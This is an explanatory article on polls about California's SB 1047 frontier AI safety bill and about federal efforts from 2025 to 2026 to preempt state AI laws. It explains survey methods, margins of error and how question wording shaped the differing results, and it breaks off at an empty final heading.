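# Public opinion polls on SB 1047 and on a federal moratorium on state AI laws

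## The two proposals and how issue polls work

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models to adopt safety measures. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the moratorium. Between May 2024 and late 2026, pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047 and Americans about the moratorium and its successors. Most polls found that both Democrats and Republicans supported SB 1047 and opposed blocking state AI laws. Polls that business groups paid for found the reverse, or came close to it. Much of the gap comes from how the questions described the two proposals.

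### SB 1047

The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, aimed it at the largest developers. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing power. The bill applied to a company that further trained an existing covered model only if the company spent more than $10 million on that training.

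The bill also covered a narrow set of harms. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage; and damage on the same scale by a model acting with little human oversight, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. A catch-all clause added other grave harms of similar severity. The bill was not about job losses, deepfakes or biased hiring software, which many people have in mind when a pollster mentions the risks of AI.

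Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and build the means to shut it down fully. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol covering how it would test for dangers and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The bill would also have protected employees who reported violations.

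The attorney general could have sued to enforce SB 1047. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the bill's $100 million cutoff, the maximum would have been about $10 million, then $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the existing Government Operations Agency would have provided oversight. The agency would have updated the computing threshold each year, with the board's approval.

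Earlier versions of the bill were stricter in several respects, which matters for any poll taken before mid-August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, lists the changes. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, gave its main duties to the Government Operations Agency, and expanded the board from five members to nine. He also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, so the bill no longer created any criminal liability. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a familiar standard in injury law, rather than provide "reasonable assurance". They faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it, though the attorney general could still ask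 a court for an injunction sooner.

A poll question that mentioned a new state agency or criminal penalties could therefore have been accurate in July and wrong a month later. The core of the bill remained safety testing for very expensive models, enforced by the attorney general.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate followed a day later. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill sorted models by cost and size, regardless of where people used them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous, and that rules for only the biggest could give the public "a false sense of security". But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

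Newsom then convened an expert working group, whose recommendations informed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it creates no new liability for harm, according to *What They Are Saying* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal override would put such laws at risk.

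### The moratorium and the later attempts at preemption

Preemption is the legal term for federal law overriding state law. It takes two forms, which poll questions often don't distinguish. A federal floor, such as the federal minimum wage, sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling sets a standard that they may not exceed. The 2025 moratorium was an extreme case because it would have blocked state AI laws without putting any federal AI rules in their place.

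The House approved the moratorium on May 22, 2025, in a large tax and budget bill that passed by 215 votes to 214. The text, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing, though not from passing, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that late changes exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

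In the Senate, Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority but, under the Byrd Rule, excludes provisions that are not mainly about the budget. A flat ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reports that states would have had to comply to receive funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion program for extending broadband, to which the bill added $500 million.

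Senators disagreed about how much money a state could lose by defying the measure. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the whole program was at risk, because federal officials could take back money they had already committed and attach the new condition when they paid it out again. Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the new $500 million. A pollster writing a question in June 2025 thus had to choose between describing the measure as a ban and describing it as a condition on a grant, which sound quite different.

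The opposition crossed party lines. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the proposal. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a softer, five-year version, then abandoned it and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the provision. The Senate adopted that amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported. Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the text once it had plainly lost, but he still favored preemption.

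In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense authorization bill, which often carries unrelated measures. President Trump publicly urged them to do so. The leaders gave up in early December for lack of support, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead.

The White House's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". It directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the state laws the administration considers onerous. States with listed laws lose access to part of their remaining broadband money. The order also calls for draft legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, but the draft may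 not preempt those on child safety, data center infrastructure (except permitting reforms) or the state's own purchase and use of AI. A poll question about Congress wiping out child protection laws therefore describes the 2025 moratorium more accurately than the order.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the following year's attempts to override state AI laws. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that its own statute already overrides some of these laws, a theory no court has endorsed. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican,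 and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years. They also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, whose original text would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

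Federal proposals then moved away from preemption. In November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would set a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats won the House that month and take control in January 2027. On December 4, 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress and noted that none would preempt stronger state laws. As of that date, no federal statute blocked the states from regulating AI.

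### How an issue poll is made

News organizations and universities pay for some issue polls, but groups with a position on a particular bill commission most of the polls about it. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that polls on AI and advocates regulating it, commissioned surveys on SB 1047, as did the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Advocacy groups and business groups later paid for polls on preemption too. Whoever commissions a poll usually helps write the questions and decides which results to publish. A paid poll can still be sound, and the safeguard is disclosure, above all of the topline (the exact questions and overall results) and the crosstabs (tables that break the results down by party, age or occupation).

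The pollster then decides whether to sample all adults, registered voters, or likely voters. Registered voters are a subset of adults, typically older and better educated. Likely voters are a smaller subset that each pollster defines by its own rules, such as past turnout or stated intention to vote. These choices alone can make two honestly conducted polls from the same week differ by a few points.

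Pollsters can find respondents through random sampling or through an opt-in web panel. In a random sample, every member of the group has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster draws names from the voter file or addresses from a postal list. Few of the people selected reply, however, so those who respond are no longer a random sample. An opt-in panel is cheaper and consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for small rewards. Nobody knows how likely a given citizen was to join the panel. Panel members may also be more at ease with technology than their neighbors, which could skew results on questions about AI.

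Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. Suppose college graduates make up 35 percent of a state's adults but 50 percent of a sample of 1,000. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person (35 divided by 50) and everyone else as 1.3 (65 divided by 50). If 70 percent of graduates and 50 percent of the others support a bill, support is 60 percent before weighting and 57 percent after. Weighting works only for traits that the pollster measures and that have reliable population figures. If panel members feel differently about technology than other people of the same age, education and party, weighting does not remove that difference.

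The margin of error is the range within which random sampling would put the true figure 95 times in 100. For a result near 50 percent it is

margin of error = 0.98 / √n

where n is the number of respondents. The 0.98 comes from multiplying 1.96, the number of standard errors that covers 95 percent of a normal distribution, by 0.5, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer when opinion splits evenly. For 1,000 people the formula gives 0.031, or about 3.1 points. To halve that, the pollster needs four times as many respondents.

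Subgroups have larger margins of error. If 300 of the 1,000 respondents are Republicans, the margin on their answers is about 5.7 points. The margin on a lead, meaning support minus opposition, is roughly double the margin on either figure. Weighting widens all of these margins somewhat; in the example above, it raises the margin for the full sample from 3.1 to 3.2 points. The formula has no strict justification for an opt-in panel, because the sampling is not random. A pollster who reports a margin for such a panel is assuming that the weighted panel behaves like a random sample.

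### Wording, leading questions and push polls

This arithmetic doesn't cover errors caused by the question itself, which can be far larger on obscure legislation. Voters have opinions about abortion or a sitting president before the interview starts, but hardly anyone has one about a computing threshold in a state bill. Most people will answer anyway if asked. In a classic experiment, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a nonexistent "Public Affairs Act," and about a third offered an opinion. When respondents know nothing about a proposal, they rely almost entirely on the pollster's description, so the result measures their reaction to that description.

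Both proposals can be summarized in opposite ways that are each partly accurate. SB 1047 required safety tests of models costing over $100 million, but it also exposed California companies to lawsuits and set up a new state board. Preemption can be described as stopping states from protecting their residents or as sparing companies from 50 different sets of state rules. A question about "a single national standard" can be especially misleading because respondents may picture a strict federal law. The 2025 moratorium offered no federal standard, so support for the phrase is weak evidence of support for the moratorium.

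A leading question goes further than selective description by using its wording or preamble to push respondents toward one answer. For instance, it might warn of catastrophic attacks just before asking about safety tests, or of start-ups fleeing the state just before asking about regulation. Reading out arguments from both sides is fairer, though the pollster still chooses how strong each one sounds. A forced-choice question, with two options and no "not sure", counts people without a view as supporters or opponents, which makes both camps look bigger than they are.

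A push poll is persuasion disguised as a survey. Callers contact thousands of voters, usually just before an election, and ask a question or two built around a damaging claim. Nobody analyzes the answers. Critics often misapply the term to slanted surveys. Campaigns also run legitimate surveys full of one-sided statements to learn which arguments move people. Those use an ordinary sample of several hundred or a thousand people, and pollsters tabulate the answers. This becomes misleading when a client publishes a figure measured after respondents heard the arguments as if it were what the public thought beforehand.

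## The 2024 polls on SB 1047

Between May and September 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 commissioned seven polls on it, six of Californians and one of voters nationwide. Support ranged from 28 to 80 percent and varied with what respondents had just read or heard about the bill.

### From May to early August

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, paid for the first poll. David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely California voters from May 18 to 22, using the voter file to contact them by phone, email and text. In its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77 percent supported the proposal, including 82 percent of Democrats and 73 percent each of Republicans and independents. The reported margin of error was 3.5 points.

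Respondents learned that California companies developing "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to test them for safety risks before release. If tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards, and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it didn't. Respondents heard no argument against the bill. Support rose to 82 percent after they heard more about its main provisions.

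The first poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), presented both sides' arguments to 1,000 Californians from web panels on July 9. It described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents accused supporters of fearmongering and expected red tape to drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most. (Open-source developers publish their models for others to use and modify.) Overall, 59 percent supported the bill, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were not sure. Democrats favored it by 71 to 10, independents by 51 to 24 and Republicans by 44 to 33.

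The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* surveyed another 1,000 California voters on August 4 and 5, when the AI company Anthropic was seeking amendments to the bill. It found 65 percent in favor of the bill and 25 percent opposed, with support from 72 percent of Democrats, 62 percent of independents and 57 percent of Republicans. Most respondents also rejected Anthropic's changes. For example, 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17 percent wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe. Ten days later, Wiener's amendments moved the bill partway toward Anthropic's position.

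AIPI's third poll came out in late August, after those amendments. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported in The American Prospect that it found 70 percent support, but he gave no party split or margin of error. The early August release also contains a 70 percent figure, but that was the share who agreed with the supporters' arguments.

### Whether support rose over the summer

Lovely later wrote in The Guardian that support for the bill had risen over time. The step from 59 percent in July to 65 percent in early August is weak evidence of that, because the July poll was much less precise than its 1,000 interviews suggest. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of 3.1 points, but AIPI reported 5.2. Solving the usual formula for the number of respondents gives the effective sample size:

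n = (0.98 / 0.052)² ≈ 355

The July poll was thus about as precise as a simple random sample of 355 people, probably because it was heavily weighted, which makes the result depend on fewer people. The ratio of actual to effective sample size, called the design effect, was about 2.8. Marquette Law School (2024) reported a design effect of 1.7 for a web survey of 1,005 people that summer, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 590.

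AIPI's early August poll had a margin of 4.9 points. When two polls are independent, the margin on the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins:

√(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1 points

The six-point rise falls short of that, so chance alone could explain it. Opposition also rose, from 20 to 25 percent, so the bill's lead barely changed, from 39 points in July to 40 in August. The undecided share changed most, falling from 22 percent to about 10. Voters may have been making up their minds, but a different mix of panel members could have produced the same shift.

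The 11-point rise from July to late August would exceed 7.1 points if the third poll had a similar margin of error. But Wiener had amended the bill by then, so the two polls covered different versions of it.

### Results that AIPI's headlines left out

AIPI announced the July results in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. It wrote that "an overwhelming majority" supported the bill and that support was "even higher" among Democrats, at 71 percent, and independents, at 51 percent, although 51 percent is lower than the overall figure of 59 percent. The announcement left out the 44 percent support among Republicans.

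The bill's 11-point lead among Republicans was also too small to be reliable. If Republicans made up a quarter of the sample, roughly their share of California's registered voters, their effective sample size was about 90. The margin of error on the lead would then be around 18 points, so Republicans might have been evenly split or slightly opposed.

Republicans supported the safety rules much more than the new regulator. In the full AI Policy Institute results, they backed safety measures for advanced AI by 66 to 9 percent, but supported creating a Frontier Model Division by only 36 to 23, with 41 percent not sure. Among all respondents, support for the division was 53 to 13, with 34 percent not sure.

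Many respondents were also unsure when AIPI asked what politicians should do. 47 percent wanted their state legislators to vote for the bill, 12 points fewer than had just supported it, while 15 percent wanted a no vote and 38 percent were not sure. 52 percent said Newsom should sign it, 14 percent said he should not and 34 percent were not sure. AIPI then asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and did not report a "not sure" option. 60 percent chose "just right", which probably includes many people with no firm view.

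When asked how their state representative's support for the bill would affect their vote, 47 percent of respondents said it "wouldn't make a difference", 38 percent said they would be more likely to vote for that person, and 16 percent said less likely. A legislator could therefore see broad approval for the bill in the poll but little electoral risk in voting no.

### The Chamber of Commerce poll

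The California Chamber of Commerce led the business coalition against SB 1047. Its *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) cited a consultant's prediction that much of the state's AI industry would close or leave. The Chamber also commissioned a poll from Bold Decision, which interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from August 9 to 12. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, the firm's Adam Rosenblatt (2024) reported 28 percent support, 46 percent opposition and 26 percent neutral, but gave no breakdown by party. He gave a margin of error of 3.09 points, the figure for a simple random sample of 1,005. It therefore doesn't account for weighting, and comparing it with AIPI's 5.2 would make the Chamber's poll look more precise than it may have been.

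Just before the question on SB 1047, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and "up to 11 million new jobs" within five years. The state then had about 18 million payroll jobs. Rosenblatt then described the bill in three statements. First, it would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". Second, "small startup companies" could face fines of tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". Third, "some say" that such "burdensome regulations" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Respondents read nothing about safety tests or the dangers the bill was meant to prevent.

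The claim about an agency was partly right. The July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), current during the interviews, would have created a Frontier Model Division. But the division's main tool would have been guidance, which developers only had to "consider". It could not have licensed models or ordered companies to pay fines. The attorney general would have had to sue, and a court would have decided the penalty. Wiener removed the division three days after the interviews ended, before the Chamber publicized the results.

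The claim about small start-ups was misleading. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill's requirements applied only above the $100 million threshold. A first penalty could not exceed 10 percent of a model's computing cost, so a $20 million fine would have required a model that cost at least $200 million. The July text had one lower threshold, though, for companies that did extensive further training on an existing covered model. It set no minimum cost, but that much training would have cost about $30 million at the computing price implied by the main threshold. A well-funded start-up might have reached that level, but a small one would not have.

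Start-ups might still have suffered indirectly, for instance if large developers had stopped releasing open models for fear of lawsuits. Opponents often made that argument, but it is very different from telling voters that small companies would have to pay the fines. Opponents did also predict that companies would leave California. However, as Lovely noted, the bill would have covered anyone doing business in the state, so a company could not have escaped it just by moving its headquarters.

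The Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter at the end of August and published the full results later that day. Lovely obtained the question's wording and published it in The American Prospect, under a headline that called the survey a push poll. Wiener told him it was the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen and that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill called the question "really badly biased" and AIPI's "much fairer". Denise Davis said for the Chamber that the wording came directly from the bill and highlighted its financial penalties.

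Bold Decision's poll was a real survey with a leading question. It was not, strictly speaking, a push poll, because the firm interviewed an ordinary sample and tabulated the answers. Davis was right that the bill contained large penalties, but the bill's text did not support the references to small start-ups or bureaucrats' orders. The 46 percent of voters who opposed the bill were therefore reacting to a one-sided and partly false description, and even then they were not a majority.

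Rosenblatt also wrote that voters feared the bill would harm innovation and jobs, but none of the five published questions asked about that.

### The two September polls

By September the bill was on Newsom's desk. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, paid YouGov to run a national online survey of 1,136 registered voters from September 11 to 13. The group announced the result in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which also cited a Latino Community Foundation poll that found 75 percent support among Latino voters in California.

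YouGov's description of the bill was almost identical to the one in the May poll, again with no opposing argument, but it added that the law could have national effects because so many AI companies are based in California. In Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were not sure. The 80 percent in the headline came from the next question, which offered only "sign it" and "reject it". The one-sided description is a more serious problem than the removal of "not sure", which raised the favorable share by only two points and the unfavorable share by eight, to 20 percent.

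The crosstabs in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) show that 90 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans wanted Newsom to sign the bill. After YouGov told respondents that the bill would also create a public cloud computing center for companies and researchers, support for signing fell to 72 percent overall and 59 percent among Republicans. This description was also inaccurate, because the California Legislature's final text only set up a group to plan such a center, and only if lawmakers funded it.

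The last poll was meant to answer the complaint that each side wrote its own questions. Daniel Colson, executive director of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), worked out the wording with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely California voters through web panels on September 13 and 14, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 68 percent among Democrats, 58 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans.

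### Three descriptions of the same bill

The table compares the Colson–Ball question with those in the May poll and the Chamber's poll.

| | David Binder Research, May | Rosenblatt for the Chamber, August | Colson and Ball for the AI Policy Institute, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | California companies building the most powerful new systems | "Small startup companies" | Developers of "large AI models" |
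| What they must do | Test before release and add reasonable safeguards | Carry out "orders from state bureaucrats" | Adopt safety protocols, conduct audits, certify compliance |
| Enforcement | Attorney general can hold companies accountable | New state agency; fines of tens of millions of dollars | New state board; civil suits by the attorney general |
| Dangers mentioned | Financial disruption, power grid failure, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
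| Case against the bill | None | Companies, investment and jobs leave California | Power concentrates in the AI industry; open-source AI suffers |
| Support | 77% | 28% | 62% |
| Opposition | Not in the published summary | 46% | 25% |

The May question was broadly accurate about testing but left out provisions that might have put people off. The April text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) already provided for a new state division and civil penalties, but respondents heard only that companies "could be held accountable". The examples of harm were fair, though disrupting the financial system or the power grid would have counted as a critical harm only above the bill's threshold for deaths or damage.

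Colson and Ball's question came closest to the actual bill. As it said, the final text required yearly audits and a signed statement of compliance, and let the attorney general sue. But the question overstated the role of the board, which would have approved an agency's regulations rather than regulated models itself. It also left out the $100 million threshold, so respondents had to guess what "large" meant. Both flaws probably reduced support for the bill. On the other hand, the question included the bill's official title, with the words "Safe and Secure Innovation", and put the supporters' argument last, where respondents may remember it best.

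The gap between 28 and 62 percent support is far too large to be sampling error. Both polls surveyed likely voters in California online, the Chamber's only a month before the other. The most plausible cause is the difference in wording, although the two firms' panels may also have differed and the bill had changed between the polls.

### What the joint poll settles

The joint poll counters the charge that AIPI got its majorities only by slanting its questions. A critic of the bill helped write the poll, and support still exceeded opposition by 37 points, with a margin of error on that lead of about six points. The poll is also better evidence of Republican support than the July poll, but its effective sample of Republicans was perhaps 200, so their true level of support could easily be a little under half rather than the 53 percent reported.

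The survey could still be biased despite Ball's involvement. AIPI ran it using web panels and its usual weighting, and in its announcement AIPI credits Ball only with helping on the questions. If the panels overrepresented people who worry about AI, careful wording would not have corrected that.

The poll also did not measure what Californians thought of SB 1047 beforehand. Respondents had just read a long paragraph about the bill, and their later answers suggest that many of their views were not firm. After reading further arguments from both sides, 54 percent agreed more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. AIPI then listed prominent people and groups in each camp, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi against it. Supporters then led by only 48 to 33. Agreeing with one camp is not the same as supporting the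 bill, so the three results are not strictly comparable. Still, the lead shrank from 37 points to 15 within one short survey, and a well-funded campaign against the bill might have narrowed it further.

The polls also produced different results on whether the states or Congress should regulate AI, but the results are compatible, because a voter can prefer a federal law and still want California to act until Congress passes one. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent thought the federal government was the best place for AI safety policy and 25 percent preferred the state. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

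## The polls of 2025 and 2026 on blocking state AI laws

The SB 1047 polls were about one California bill. From May 2025, pollsters asked Americans more broadly whether states should be free to regulate AI. When asked directly, between 16 and 37 percent wanted to stop states from doing so. But when Morning Consult had voters choose between one national policy and 50 state ones, more than 70 percent chose the national policy. As in the California polls, the two results are compatible, because many Americans want the federal government to lead on AI but don't want it to bar states from passing their own laws.

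### The ten-year moratorium

A week after the House approved the moratorium, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported a survey of 1,022 voters by Echelon Insights. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online and had led 77 organizations in opposing the measure. Of the voters surveyed, 59 percent opposed using the budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent. Fifty-two percent of all voters said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15 percent said it made them more likely to.

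When Echelon asked voters whether they agreed that AI's advances are exciting but risky, and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", 81 percent did, compared with the 59 percent who opposed the provision itself. Mahoning Matters reported that 81 percent also agreed, and 12 percent disagreed, that Congress should not ban state laws protecting children online. The 59 percent is the better measure of opposition, because such statements give only one side's argument and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

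The plainest question that summer came from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that had criticized the moratorium. On June 18, YouGov asked 763 people who voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed legislation in Congress that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55 percent opposed it, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were not sure. Thirty-six percent were strongly opposed and 7 percent were strongly in favor. Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points.

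YouGov gave no arguments for either side. It described the House's flat ban, and the Senate's condition on broadband money might have drawn less opposition. But YouGov also didn't mention that there were no federal rules to replace the state ones, and doing so might have increased opposition.

### One national policy or 50 state ones

A poll for TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, seems to contradict these results. Morning Consult interviewed 2,065 registered voters online on June 3 and 4 for TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), and TechNet announced that 76 percent preferred a single national policy on AI development.

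Respondents had to choose, "even if neither is exactly right", between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence". They could not answer "not sure", although 22 percent had given no opinion on the previous question. The state option sounds more chaotic than the national one. The national option didn't specify how strict the policy would be or whether states could go beyond it. The moratorium itself included no such national policy.

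Morning Consult asked this question twice. The first time, 71 percent chose the national policy. Respondents then read a series of statements, nearly all favorable to national rules. For example, they read that 50 changing sets of state laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI, and were asked how much they worried that fragmented laws would help China. They read only one sentence making the case for the states, which was that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. When asked again, 76 percent chose the national policy. By the published counts, the change was 4.3 points, from 1,473 respondents to 1,561.

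In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), for which Morning Consult interviewed 1,978 registered voters from November 22 to 24, 71 percent chose the national policy at first and 75 percent chose it after the arguments. The result therefore came mostly from the choice respondents were offered rather than from the arguments. Even the 71 percent was not a neutral baseline, because respondents had already answered questions about Chinese competition and judged a statement in favor of a national standard.

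The November survey also asked who should decide on AI laws, and 49 percent said Congress while 17 percent said the president. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws less than three weeks later. TechNet's supporters in Washington could cite the poll to argue for a national policy, but they could not easily use it to defend the order.

A neutral question produces much the same preference for national leadership. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, using a panel built by random sampling. It asked whether the federal government or state governments should "take the lead" on regulating AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were not sure. Leaving out the unsure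 gives

52 / (52 + 15) ≈ 78 percent

for the federal government, slightly more than TechNet's figure. So TechNet's poll was a reasonable measure of which level of government Americans would rather see in charge, among those willing to choose. It was a poor measure of support for blocking state laws, since the federal government can lead without excluding the states. In Echelon's May 2025 survey, 73 percent wanted both to regulate AI.

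Fox News got a much more even split by offering more options. Its pollsters, one Democratic firm and one Republican, drew 1,001 registered voters at random from the national voter file and interviewed them just after Trump signed the order. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported that 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent wanted state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The states came out ahead of Congress only because support for federal oversight was divided between Congress and the president, who together had 35 percent.

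A Fox News poll in May 2026 asked voters to rate each institution separately. Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 54 percent thought the industry should have "a great deal of responsibility" for regulation, while 51 percent said the same of the federal government and 39 percent of the states. These figures add up to well over 100 percent, so many voters wanted more than one of the three to be heavily involved.

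### A floor or a ceiling

In November 2025, House leaders were trying to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. YouGov, again polling for the Institute for Family Studies, asked voters about adding a provision to "a military spending bill" that would block states from regulating AI. The institute reported that 57 percent opposed this, 19 percent supported it and 24 percent were not sure. Support and opposition were both within two points of the June results, even though the question now mentioned the military and no longer mentioned ten years. Voters seem to have been reacting to the idea of blocking states, regardless of the bill or the time limit.

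YouGov didn't tell respondents in either question what would replace the state laws. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that opposed preemption, surveyed 2,257 likely voters through a web panel on November 24 and 25. Its poll is the most informative of the year because the group asked the same people about the issue in several ways.

The first form was close to YouGov's. In Demand Progress's *National AI Toplines* (2025), respondents read that a bill in Congress would prevent states from passing their own AI laws. Fifty-two percent thought states should be allowed to pass such laws, and 35 percent thought they should not. Support for blocking states was nearly twice as high as in YouGov's November poll. This may be because Demand Progress asked people to choose between two general principles, whereas YouGov asked them to approve a specific act of Congress. The two panels may also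 have differed. Earlier questions in the Demand Progress poll, about trust in technology companies and the need for safety standards, don't explain the gap, because they would more likely have turned people against the bill.

Later in the survey, Demand Progress asked respondents to choose between "a single national standard" that states could not go beyond and "a minimum federal standard" to which states could add their own rules. The minimum standard was chosen by 53 percent and the single standard by 34 percent, while 13 percent were not sure. Morning Consult's poll for TechNet did not offer a minimum standard. The 71 percent who picked a national policy in that poll must have included many people who would have picked a minimum standard if they could.

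Demand Progress then tested the main argument for a compromise, that blocking state laws would make sense if Congress also required large AI companies to be transparent. Adding the federal requirement did not make blocking state laws more popular, as 31 percent agreed that a federal standard would justify it and 56 percent thought states should still be able to add rules.

These later results are less reliable than the first. The number of respondents fell steadily from 2,257 at the start to 1,529 on the floor-or-ceiling question and 1,468 on the last, which suggests that about a third quit partway through. Those who stayed may have cared more about AI or politics. They had also just answered three questions about a fight between Democrats and Republicans over the defense bill.

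AIPI made a similar comparison, without naming the parties, in a January 2026 survey of 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts. In the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), 52 percent said states should be allowed to set their own AI regulations and 33 percent said they should not. On the next question, which made the federal alternative explicit, 49 percent wanted states to be able to regulate "even if the federal government also regulates AI", and 37 percent wanted only the federal government to do so, with federal law overriding state law. The lead for the states fell from 19 points to 12. The AI Policy Institute's announcement, *New Polling* (2026), featured the 81 percent support for safety rules in those districts and left out both questions about the states.

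### Until Congress acts

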